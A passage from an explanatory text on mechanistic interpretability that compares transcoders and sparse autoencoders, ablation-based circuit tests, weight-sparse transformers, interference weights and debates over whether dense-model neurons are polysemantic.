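$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the true vectors and the $r_j$ are the learned ones. Suppose the true vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a method learns $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. All four have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the dot product. Each true vector has a similarity of 0.8 with its best match, so their mean, the MMCS, is 0.8.

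Another method might learn $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The best matches are then 1 and 0.6, so the MMCS is again 0.8. The scores are equal even though this method found one vector exactly and the other only roughly, while the first method found neither exactly.

In the main experiment, the transcoder's output vectors had an MMCS of 0.709 with the true value vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. The normalised reconstruction error, for which 0 is perfect, was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE. The transcoder recovered the key vectors less well, with an MMCS of 0.564. The SAE has no counterpart to the key vectors because it never receives the MLP's input.

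Korznikov and colleagues describe the gap in value vectors as an improvement of 52.6%. Measuring from chance is more informative, as with the AutoInterp score. The formula for random directions in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives an expected MMCS of about 0.24 for 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions. The transcoder is 0.47 above that level and the SAE 0.22, so the transcoder's margin is about twice as large. If the true value vectors cluster, the chance level could be higher.

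Neither method came close to recovering all the neurons exactly. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. If every neuron were either recovered perfectly or matched only at the chance level, the scores would mean the transcoder recovered about 62% of them and the SAE about 30%. If instead most neurons had a similarity near the average, hardly any would be recovered exactly. The artificial data suggests that common neurons are probably recovered better than rare ones, but Korznikov and colleagues report no breakdown by frequency.

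### Why predicting a computation may constrain the answer more

The transcoder never receives the vector it has to produce, which may make its task harder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this difficulty is an advantage, because it rules out solutions that rebuild the output well but have little to do with how the MLP produced it.

Different combinations of neurons can produce the same output. Suppose three neurons have the value vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The output $(1, 1)$ could come from the third neuron alone or from the other two together. An SAE receives only the output, and since it is limited to a few units, it may use one unit in both cases. The inputs are likely to differ between the cases, because the third neuron has its own key vector. A transcoder receives the inputs and can use that difference to distinguish the cases.

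A less interesting explanation for the result is that the transcoder, with eight active units, has the same formula as the MLP it imitates, apart from the biases and the ReLU. If it learned the MLP's weights, its error would be zero. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the SAE could also represent the true answer, since its decoder could hold the true value vectors. But the SAE's encoder would have to infer from the output which neurons had fired, using a single matrix and TopK. Overlap between value vectors can make that inference wrong even with a perfect decoder, as in the triangle example, where two features present together appeared at half their strength.

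To test whether the matching formula explains the gap, Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active units and the rule for selecting them. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Setting | Transcoder: MMCS | SAE: MMCS | Transcoder: error | SAE: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
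| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The transcoder did better in every setting, including those in which its selection rule no longer matched the MLP's. The table also shows that a better fit to the output isn't the only reason for this advantage. With four active units, the transcoder has about the same error as the SAE with 16 (0.024 and 0.025), but it matches the neurons that produce the output much better, with an MMCS of 0.661 compared with 0.469.

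These runs weaken the objection about the matching formula but do not remove it. In every setting, a transcoder unit still multiplies a key vector by the input and adds a value vector to the output, as a neuron does. This similarity could help the transcoder even when the selection rules differ. A harder test would use a network whose MLP computes its output differently but still has known units.

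Some evidence from ordinary models suggests that transcoders find neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 78% to 93% of the MLP's neurons had a close match in a transcoder, depending on the transcoder's size. However, most of the transcoders' units matched no neuron, and these unmatched units varied more between training runs. An MMCS of 0.709 also leaves open the possibility that a transcoder predicts the MLP's output through a different mechanism. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this can happen, and that such a transcoder may fail on unfamiliar data.

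### How far "ground truth" applies

Korznikov and colleagues call the Sparse Transformer's neurons an "operational ground truth". The term is accurate as a description of how the MLP computes its output. The MLP adds up these neurons' value vectors and no others, so a method that returns different vectors has not described the MLP's weights, even if its reconstruction is good.

Single neurons may still not be the best units for describing the computation. Suppose two neurons always fire together at equal strength, with the value vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A transcoder could represent both with one unit that adds a multiple of $(1, 1)$, which would simplify the description without losing anything. But the cosine similarity of $(1, 1)$ to each value vector is only 0.71, so this would be a partial failure as measured by MMCS. It isn't known how often this happens in the Sparse Transformer,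 but researchers could find out by checking which neurons fire on the same tokens.

MMCS measures how well a method recovers the model's neurons, whether or not those neurons match human concepts. A method gets full credit for recovering a neuron that responds to two unrelated patterns, and none for finding a clean concept that the model spreads over several neurons. The evidence that the neurons stand for concepts comes from the dashboards and an AutoInterp score that still lacks a control with an untrained network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that transcoders find this model's neurons better than SAEs do, but much weaker evidence about which method is better at finding concepts.

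The comparison also comes from one layer of one small model. Korznikov and colleagues say that its neurons mostly capture surface patterns, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, and that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size. A larger model could have features that are harder for both methods or change which does better.

The reconstruction gap between transcoders and SAEs is smaller in at least one other network. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two methods at three depths of the image generator FLUX.1, using the same architecture and training for both. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' error was similar to the SAEs' or modestly lower, whereas in the Sparse Transformer it was almost four times lower. The true features of FLUX.1 are unknown, so that experiment can't show which method came closer to them. Researchers could repeat the comparison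 in the Sparse Transformer's other four layers and in the wider and narrower versions that its designers have released, although all of these were trained on the same stories.

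## Removing and changing units to see what the model does

A neuron in the Sparse Transformer can fire without affecting the next token. Its value vector may point in a direction that no later layer responds to, a later layer may cancel its output, or other neurons may already supply the same information. To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers change the unit's activation and run the model again. The simplest test is ablation, which sets the activation to zero.

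### What an ablation measures

How much an ablation lowers a token's probability depends partly on how high that probability was. At a probability of 0.98, the log-odds of "eat" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of all other tokens together) are 3.9. If a neuron contributes 1 to the log-odds, removing it lowers the probability to about 0.95. At a probability of 0.5, removing a neuron with the same contribution lowers it to 0.27, a drop seven times as large. A neuron can therefore seem unimportant only because the token's probability was already high.

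Ablation can also miss redundant neurons. When either of two neurons is enough for the model to produce "eat", removing one changes little, so someone who tested neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

In a TopK network, it also matters whether the experimenter zeroes a neuron before or after TopK picks the largest activations. In the six-neuron MLP described earlier, neurons 5 and 1 were active at $x = (2, 1)$ and the output was $(2.5, 2.0)$. Zeroing neuron 5 after the selection leaves only neuron 1, so the output is $(0, 2.0)$. Zeroing it before the selection lets neuron 3 take the free place, and the output becomes

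$$2.0\,v_1 + 1.9\,v_3 = (0,\ 0.1)$$

These results are very different, though the experiments sound the same. Korznikov and colleagues say only that their ablations zero neurons, which could describe either procedure.

### The circuit behind "eat"

They looked for the smallest circuit that accounts for the model's prediction of "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They first ranked neurons by how much each one affects the probability of "eat", then used a beam search to build the circuit one neuron at a time. At each step, the search extended several of the best circuits found so far and kept the best results, so that one poor early choice wouldn't spoil the outcome.

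Two scores determine when the circuit is good enough:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})} \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability in the intact model. $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. Faithfulness, $F$, measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the prediction and should be close to 1. Completeness, $C$, measures whether the model can still make the prediction without the circuit and, despite its name, should be close to 0.

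A circuit of eleven neurons was enough for a faithfulness of 0.956 and a completeness of 0.198. The intact model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.983, the circuit alone assigns it 0.940, and the model without the circuit assigns it 0.195. Although the faithfulness score is close to 1, the chance of some other word rises from 1.7% in the intact model to 6% in the circuit alone.

Korznikov and colleagues sort the 11 neurons into three groups:

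- token neurons in the first layer, which fire on "for", "something" and "to"
- concept neurons in the first two layers, for a character's hunger and for the identity of a named character
- output neurons in the last three layers, which promote verbs in general or "eat" in particular

The readout for the token "to" can't contain all of these. The neurons for "for" and "something" fire on earlier tokens, and only attention, which the readout omits, can carry their effect to the end of the sentence. Explaining a prediction therefore requires looking at the readouts of the earlier tokens as well.

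The designers interpreted the circuit as a small program that predicts a verb for eating when a named, hungry character went looking for something to do. To test this, they set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin", "point" and "wonder" rose.

This is good evidence that the neuron's value vector affects words for eating, but weaker evidence about the neuron's role in the original sentence. The edit made the neuron's activation negative, at five times its usual strength, and no text can produce that because ReLU never outputs a negative value. A more natural test would replace "hungry" with "tired", record the neuron's activation, and copy that value into the original sentence. If "eat" became much less likely, the neuron would matter at strengths that occur on real text.

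### What zeroing everything else does

The faithfulness test changes the model far more drastically than removing 11 neurons does. Up to about 400 neurons can be active across the prompt, and the test switches off all but those in the circuit. It leaves attention and the embeddings in place, but the remaining neurons receive vectors unlike those they received in training.

Normalisation adds another distortion. Suppose the circuit contributes a vector of length 3 to the residual stream, and the other neurons contribute a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The sum has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the circuit's contribution has length 0.6. If the other neurons are set to zero, the circuit's contribution has length 1 after rescaling. Its influence on the next layer has grown by two thirds, although its neurons fire exactly as before.

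Many researchers prefer mean ablation, which freezes a removed unit at its average activation. As Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, explain, this removes the variation that depends on the input but keeps the unit's usual level. For one neuron in the Sparse Transformer, the choice hardly matters, because a neuron that is silent on 999 of 1,000 tokens has an average close to zero. It can matter a great deal for thousands of neurons together. If $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activation of neuron $i$, then

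$$\sum_{i} \bar{a}_i\, v_i = \text{the average output of the MLP}$$

Later layers learned to work with this constant background. Mean ablation would keep it, and zeroing removes it.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. After "The cat saw a mouse and started to", the full model gives "chase" a probability of 0.815, but a circuit of 20 neurons gives it 0.906, for a faithfulness of 1.11. The neurons outside the circuit evidently make "chase" less likely on balance, perhaps because they promote other verbs. A score above 1 therefore means that the circuit behaves differently from the full model, just as a score below 1 does.

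The same effect can hide mistakes in circuits with good scores. Suppose a search leaves out one neuron that adds 1 to the log-odds of "eat" and another that subtracts 1. The errors cancel, so the circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it lacks two neurons that matter. A search that adds neurons until the score reaches 0.95 can easily stop at such a point. The designers also scored each circuit on the prompt they had used to find it, so the scores don't show whether the "eat" circuit would work on a different prompt, such as one about a hungry girl named Lily.

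### Fifteen more prompts

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 other prompts in the style of TinyStories. Circuits of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95 on 14 of them. Across those 14 prompts and the one about Jack, the median circuit had 12 neurons. The table shows some of the clearest contrasts.

| Prompt and predicted word | Full probability | Neurons for $F \geq 0.95$ | $C$ of that circuit | Neurons for $C \leq 0.2$ |
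|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack … looking for something to **eat** | 0.983 | 11 | 0.20 | 11 |
| The baby dropped her toy and started to **cry** | 0.838 | 15 | 0.01 | 3 |
| … before sitting at the dinner **table** | 0.988 | 19 | 0.01 | 4 |
| … ran out the **door** | 0.999 | 49 | 0.02 | 27 |
| She brushed her hair and looked in the **mirror** | 0.999 | 3 | 0.91 | More than 50 |
| … in colorful shiny **paper** | 0.977 | More than 50 | – | 18 |

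Removing three neurons destroys the prediction for "cry", but reproducing it takes 15. For "mirror", three neurons reproduce the prediction, but removing them barely weakens it, so a small circuit can be a sufficient explanation without being the only one. Only nine of the 16 prompts have a circuit that passes both tests at the size where faithfulness first reaches 0.95.

The designers attribute cases like "mirror" to redundant pathways. Alternatively, attention and the embeddings, which both tests leave in place, may produce much of the prediction without any neurons. Scoring an empty circuit, with every neuron set to zero, would help to separate the two explanations. If the model still predicted "mirror", the three neurons would account for little of the prediction.

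The prompts are also easier than ordinary text. The designers chose only prompts for which the model gives the target word a probability of at least 0.80, and many end in a stock phrase. The model's validation loss of 1.466 corresponds to a typical probability of only

$$e^{-1.466} \approx 0.23$$

for the correct token. Where several continuations are plausible, more neurons may matter, and a circuit would have to reproduce the balance between the alternatives. The median of 12 neurons is a result about confident predictions.

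### Editing features in the ParityTransformer

Removing a unit shows that the model needs it. Swapping one unit for another can show something more specific, namely that the unit carries a particular piece of information. Mack and colleagues tried this on three tasks that other researchers had already studied in detail:

- **Indirect object:** after a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should predict "Anna".
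- **Gendered pronoun:** after "The nurse said that", models tend to predict "she", and after "The doctor said that", "he".
- **Greater-than:** after "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", the next digit should be greater than 3.

Each test used a pair of prompts with different answers. The researchers ran both and compared the active features at one layer. They then edited one, two or four features of the first prompt, each time choosing the edit that brought the first prompt's vector closest to the second's. They inserted the edited vector at the last token and counted a success if the second prompt's answer now had a higher logit than the first's.

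On all three tasks, the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than SAEs trained on a comparable dense model. The difference was smallest on the indirect-object task. Mack and colleagues suggest this is because the task relies mostly on attention, where the ParityTransformer has no bottleneck.

The method favours the ParityTransformer because one edit could replace a feature with a different one and change its strength too. In an SAE, one edit could change only the strength of a single feature, so the same replacement took two edits.

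The other problem is that the two models were edited at different depths. For the pronoun and greater-than tasks, the researchers edited the dense model at layer 1 of 24, because replacing that layer's MLP output at every token had almost completely changed the answer. But they edited features only at the last token. In "The nurse said that", the occupation comes two tokens earlier, and by layer 1 little information about it may have reached "that". In that case, even edits to perfect SAE features might fail. The ParityTransformer was edited at layers 6 and 10 for these tasks, after attention had had more layers in which to move the information. Inserting the entire vector from the second prompt at the last token would show how many successes were possible in each model. Without that figure, the results show that edits to a few built-in features can change an answer, but not that these features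 are better than an SAE's.

Mack and colleagues also tested steering, in which a researcher strengthens chosen features while the model writes, to push the text towards a topic. For each of 100 topics, such as religion, space and war, they selected the features that were more active on texts about that topic than on other texts. GPT-4o-mini then rated the steered text for the presence of the topic and for fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

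The ParityTransformer reached a peak topic score of about 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for the dense model steered with an SAE. It also lost less fluency as the steering grew stronger. The researchers attribute this to later bottlenecks, which keep only the strongest features and so discard some of the disturbance that steering causes. But both topic scores are very low, since the judge was told to give 0.5 for "very subtle hints". The ParityTransformer was also steered at every layer and the dense model at only one, although each setup had worked better for its model in early trials. The difference in fluency is the more useful result because it is consistent with how the bottlenecks work.

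A feature's connections to later parts of the network also predict how well it steers the model, according to a preliminary note in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team. A full account of a model would therefore have to describe the connections as well as the units.

### Models with few connections

In the Sparse Transformer, few neurons are active at once, but every neuron reads from and writes to all 256 coordinates of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations mildly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

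These models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could still solve it with every other unit frozen at its average. The units included attention-head channels, so these circuits cover part of the computation that the Sparse Transformer's circuits leave out. At the same task loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Removing a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

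The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and 9 connections, so it can be followed completely. An early MLP has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

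Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all previous tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. The same two brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model wrongly closes one.

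Gao and colleagues used this mechanism to predict that long lists would cause errors, and they did, even in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a good ablation score, because the predicted behaviour had not been used to find the circuit.

Good ablation scores alone may mislead even in these models. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect how the full model computes its answers. This can happen because the algorithm looks for the smallest set of units that solves the task, and the full model may solve it another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation measures faithfulness imperfectly. They think full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with those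 from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

The high cost of training weight-sparse models has led researchers to look for sparse connections in finished dense models. Yan and colleagues approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ as a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. In tests on GPT-2 and several Qwen models, circuits built from these units generally needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. Fitting the units took less than 1% as much data as fitting transcoders. Researchers still have to interpret the smaller circuits.

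### Describing single weights

A circuit explains what its units do on only one task. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine, and the other 32 presumably serve other purposes. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across all kinds of text.

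They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule $f$, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule holds, and then only where it does not:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}} \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

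$\text{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, and $\Delta\text{CE}$ is the change in loss from removing the weight everywhere. $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule holds, and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it is present only where the rule does not hold.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0040. Restoring the weight only where the rule holds leaves the loss 0.0006 above normal, so recovery is 0.85. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold leaves the loss 0.0034 above normal, so the inverse score is 0.15. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25, and the rule holds on at most half of all tokens.

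| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. The two models trained on simple stories give the cleanest comparison, because they share the same data and architecture. Sparse weights were about six times as likely to pass the strictest test. This result depended on the new samples, because on the original text even the dense models seemed to have many weights with good descriptions.

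The scoring is more lenient than it looks. If removing a weight affected the loss only at the same token, recovery and the inverse score would always sum to 1, making the inverse score redundant. In three examples from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the sums are 1.00, 1.06 and 0.98. The inverse score also can't detect a rule that is too broad. If a weight matters only on "import" and "from", the rule "any lower-case word" would recover its entire effect and have an inverse score of 0. The only safeguard against such rules is the loose limit of half of all tokens.

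The method misses some weights that may have a clear role, because its rules describe nearby tokens and can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same, so the gap between sparse and dense models is more reliable than any single percentage.

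Examining single weights can reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the code model fires mainly on numbers, but several of its nine input weights matter for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count zeros as explained. Because 98% to 99% of the weights are zero, this conclusion would hold even if no nonzero weight had an explanation.

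### Interference weights

In a model with dense weights, connections can be misleading even when the units at both ends are easy to read. If one neuron writes the value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream and a later neuron has the key vector $k_j$, the direct connection between them has the strength

$$w_{ij} = k_j \cdot v_i$$

apart from rescaling. Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the network doesn't store it as a separate number. When thousands of vectors share a few hundred dimensions, most pairs overlap a little and some overlap a lot by accident. An interference weight is a virtual weight of this accidental kind, which is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

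In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic identified these weights in a trained language model. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits. There were about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

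For example, the model splits the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" into several tokens and correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone who interpreted the model by reading its weights directly would find a strong connection that only ever makes predictions worse.

To find the connections that matter, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. The helpfulness of a weight is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so harmful weights have a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight that adds $a$ to the logit of a single token with probability $p$, effectiveness is the average over the text of

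$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, a^2\, p\,(1 - p)$$

A weight that adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.00045, while a weight that adds only 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105, more than 200 times as much. The connection to "utions" can persist because the rest of the network makes that token so unlikely that the error has almost no effect, and correcting it would mean changing vectors that many other connections share.

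When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The size of a virtual weight is an unreliable guide, though the largest weights aren't always misleading. Those of a feature for Chinese text pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, as one would expect.

Removing interference did not make the whole model readable. Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% increased it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million of the original 331 million connections, in a model with a single layer. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is almost three times the number of parameters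 in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is their choice of units, and that the same computation might need far fewer connections between better ones. Some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too.

In an earlier Transformer Circuits Thread note on a toy model, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggested that interference weights could decide whether researchers can ever read a whole network from its weights. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the big advantage of weight-sparse models is that they don't have interference weights. The Sparse Transformer lacks this advantage because it limits activations but leaves the weights dense. It has about 67 million virtual weights between the neurons of any two layers, and nobody has measured how many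 are interference. The connections in Korznikov and colleagues' "eat" circuit avoid this problem because they represent causal influence on one prompt, but they may therefore not hold for any other sentence.

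## Observing ordinary dense models neuron by neuron

Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer because they thought the neurons of ordinary models were polysemantic. In 2026, several research groups challenged that view. If a dense model's neurons already have clear meanings, researchers can make readouts for existing models, including very large ones, without training a new network or fitting a transcoder. Nearly all the evidence that dense models have such neurons comes from large models, while most of the evidence against it comes from small ones.

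### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

The best-controlled evidence that dense neurons mix patterns comes from the Sparse Transformer. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons (the student) to imitate the sparse MLP in the third layer, which has 8,192 (the teacher). The student had no TopK rule, and it trained for 50,000 steps only to reproduce the teacher's outputs from its inputs, not to predict text. Its normalised error was 0.078, compared with 0.010 for the 8,192-unit transcoder they fitted to the same layer.

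To find out which teacher neurons a student neuron $s_j$ had taken over, they averaged the activation of each teacher neuron $t_i$ over the tokens on which $s_j$ was active:

$$b(t_i \mid s_j) \propto \mathbb{E}[\,t_i \mid s_j \text{ is active}\,]$$

They rescaled these averages to sum to one, so that each teacher neuron has a share of the student neuron's "mass". About 150 teacher neurons made up 80% of a student neuron's mass. In the other direction, about 20 student neurons made up 80% of a teacher neuron's mass.

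This asymmetry follows from the sizes of the two layers, although the designers call it the expected signature of superposition. Twenty of 1,024 neurons and 150 of 8,192 are both about 2%. A perfectly even spread would give 819 and 6,554 neurons, again a ratio of eight. The concentration of the mass on only 2% of the neurons is informative, and a random baseline did not reproduce it.

The figure of 150 also overstates how many patterns a student neuron responds to. Up to eight teacher neurons fire on each token. If a student neuron copied one of them perfectly and all eight were equally strong, that teacher neuron would receive only an eighth of the mass. The rest would go to neurons that happened to fire on the same tokens.

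Neuron 310 of the student is a clearer case of mixing. Its four most influential teacher neurons have nothing obvious in common:

- one fires on "own" and promotes body parts
- one fires on "they" and promotes verbs
- one fires on "together" and promotes "again" and "in"
- one fires on "upon" and promotes time expressions, presumably because of "once upon a time"

A neuron has only one value vector, so if neuron 310 does the work of all four, it promotes body parts, verbs and time expressions together whenever it fires, and other neurons have to cancel whatever doesn't fit. The weights partly support this picture. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher's value vectors, weighted by mass, and compared this average with the student neuron's own value vector. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled baseline, and the key vectors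 gave a similar result. But a similarity of 0.60 means the average accounts for only $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the student vector's squared length.

Korznikov and colleagues also conclude that the student absorbs co-occurring features into the same neurons, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Teacher neurons that often fire together have more similar distributions over the student's neurons than teacher neurons that rarely do. The average distance was 0.29 for the first kind of pair and 0.44 for the second, where 0 means identical. But two teacher neurons that fired on exactly the same tokens would have a distance of 0 in any student, because their distributions would be averaged over the same tokens.

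The experiment shows that dense neurons mix patterns when a layer has to imitate one eight times as wide. A model that learns from text could do something else, such as learn fewer or broader features. The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the same stories to the same loss as the Sparse Transformer, is closer to the ordinary case. Its AutoInterp score of 0.605 is poor, but the score doesn't show whether its neurons resemble neuron 310 or have some other problem.

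### Goodfire's case for native neurons

The most widely discussed argument on the other side came from Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that both share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

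Cammarata also retrained the model with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99% to 100% in the new version. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes stayed readable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. Cammarata explains most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's pattern extends to related patterns during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

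The neurons of most recent language models differ from those of the Sparse Transformer in having two key vectors, a gate vector $g_i$ and an "up" vector $u_i$:

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the gate's dot product is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.86. An up value of 0.5 then produces an activation of 1.43, and an up value of −0.5 produces −1.43. The sign determines whether the neuron adds its value vector or the opposite vector. Cammarata therefore treats the two signs as separate "poles", much as Mack and colleagues count each sign of a ParityTransformer feature separately. SiLU's output is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every neuron has some activation on every token, and any readout of such a model needs a cut-off.

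In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on judgement. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and readers may disagree about whether these are all the same job. Cammarata says the figures change with the threshold for weak activations and warns against treating them as precise.

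The essay drew praise and scepticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because a researcher could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer.

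Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router picks a few blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts on every forward pass raised the loss by 2.9%. By comparison, the formula fitted to the Sparse Transformer and its sister models predicts that halving the width of every MLP would raise the loss by about 2.7%.

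Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's meaning by its role in the network. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and then group its firings into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that dominated in its effects. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron after experimenting with it, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

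- **Detection:** a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** the judge predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the team put these predictions in place of the real activations. This recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- **Synthesis:** a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

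The simulation score is easy to overread because it is a percentage of what the best possible replacement for a neuron would recover, not of the full increase in loss from removing the neuron. If removal raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% means that the predictions undo about 0.0058, or 58% of the increase. Simulation is still a stricter test than detection, because a description that is roughly right about the topic but wrong about the token would recover little. Synthesis shows that a description captures what drives a neuron to its peak, but doesn't show whether it captures what the neuron does the rest of the time.

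Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The researchers' descriptions of neurons also work best in those ranges. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

### How many neurons a token needs

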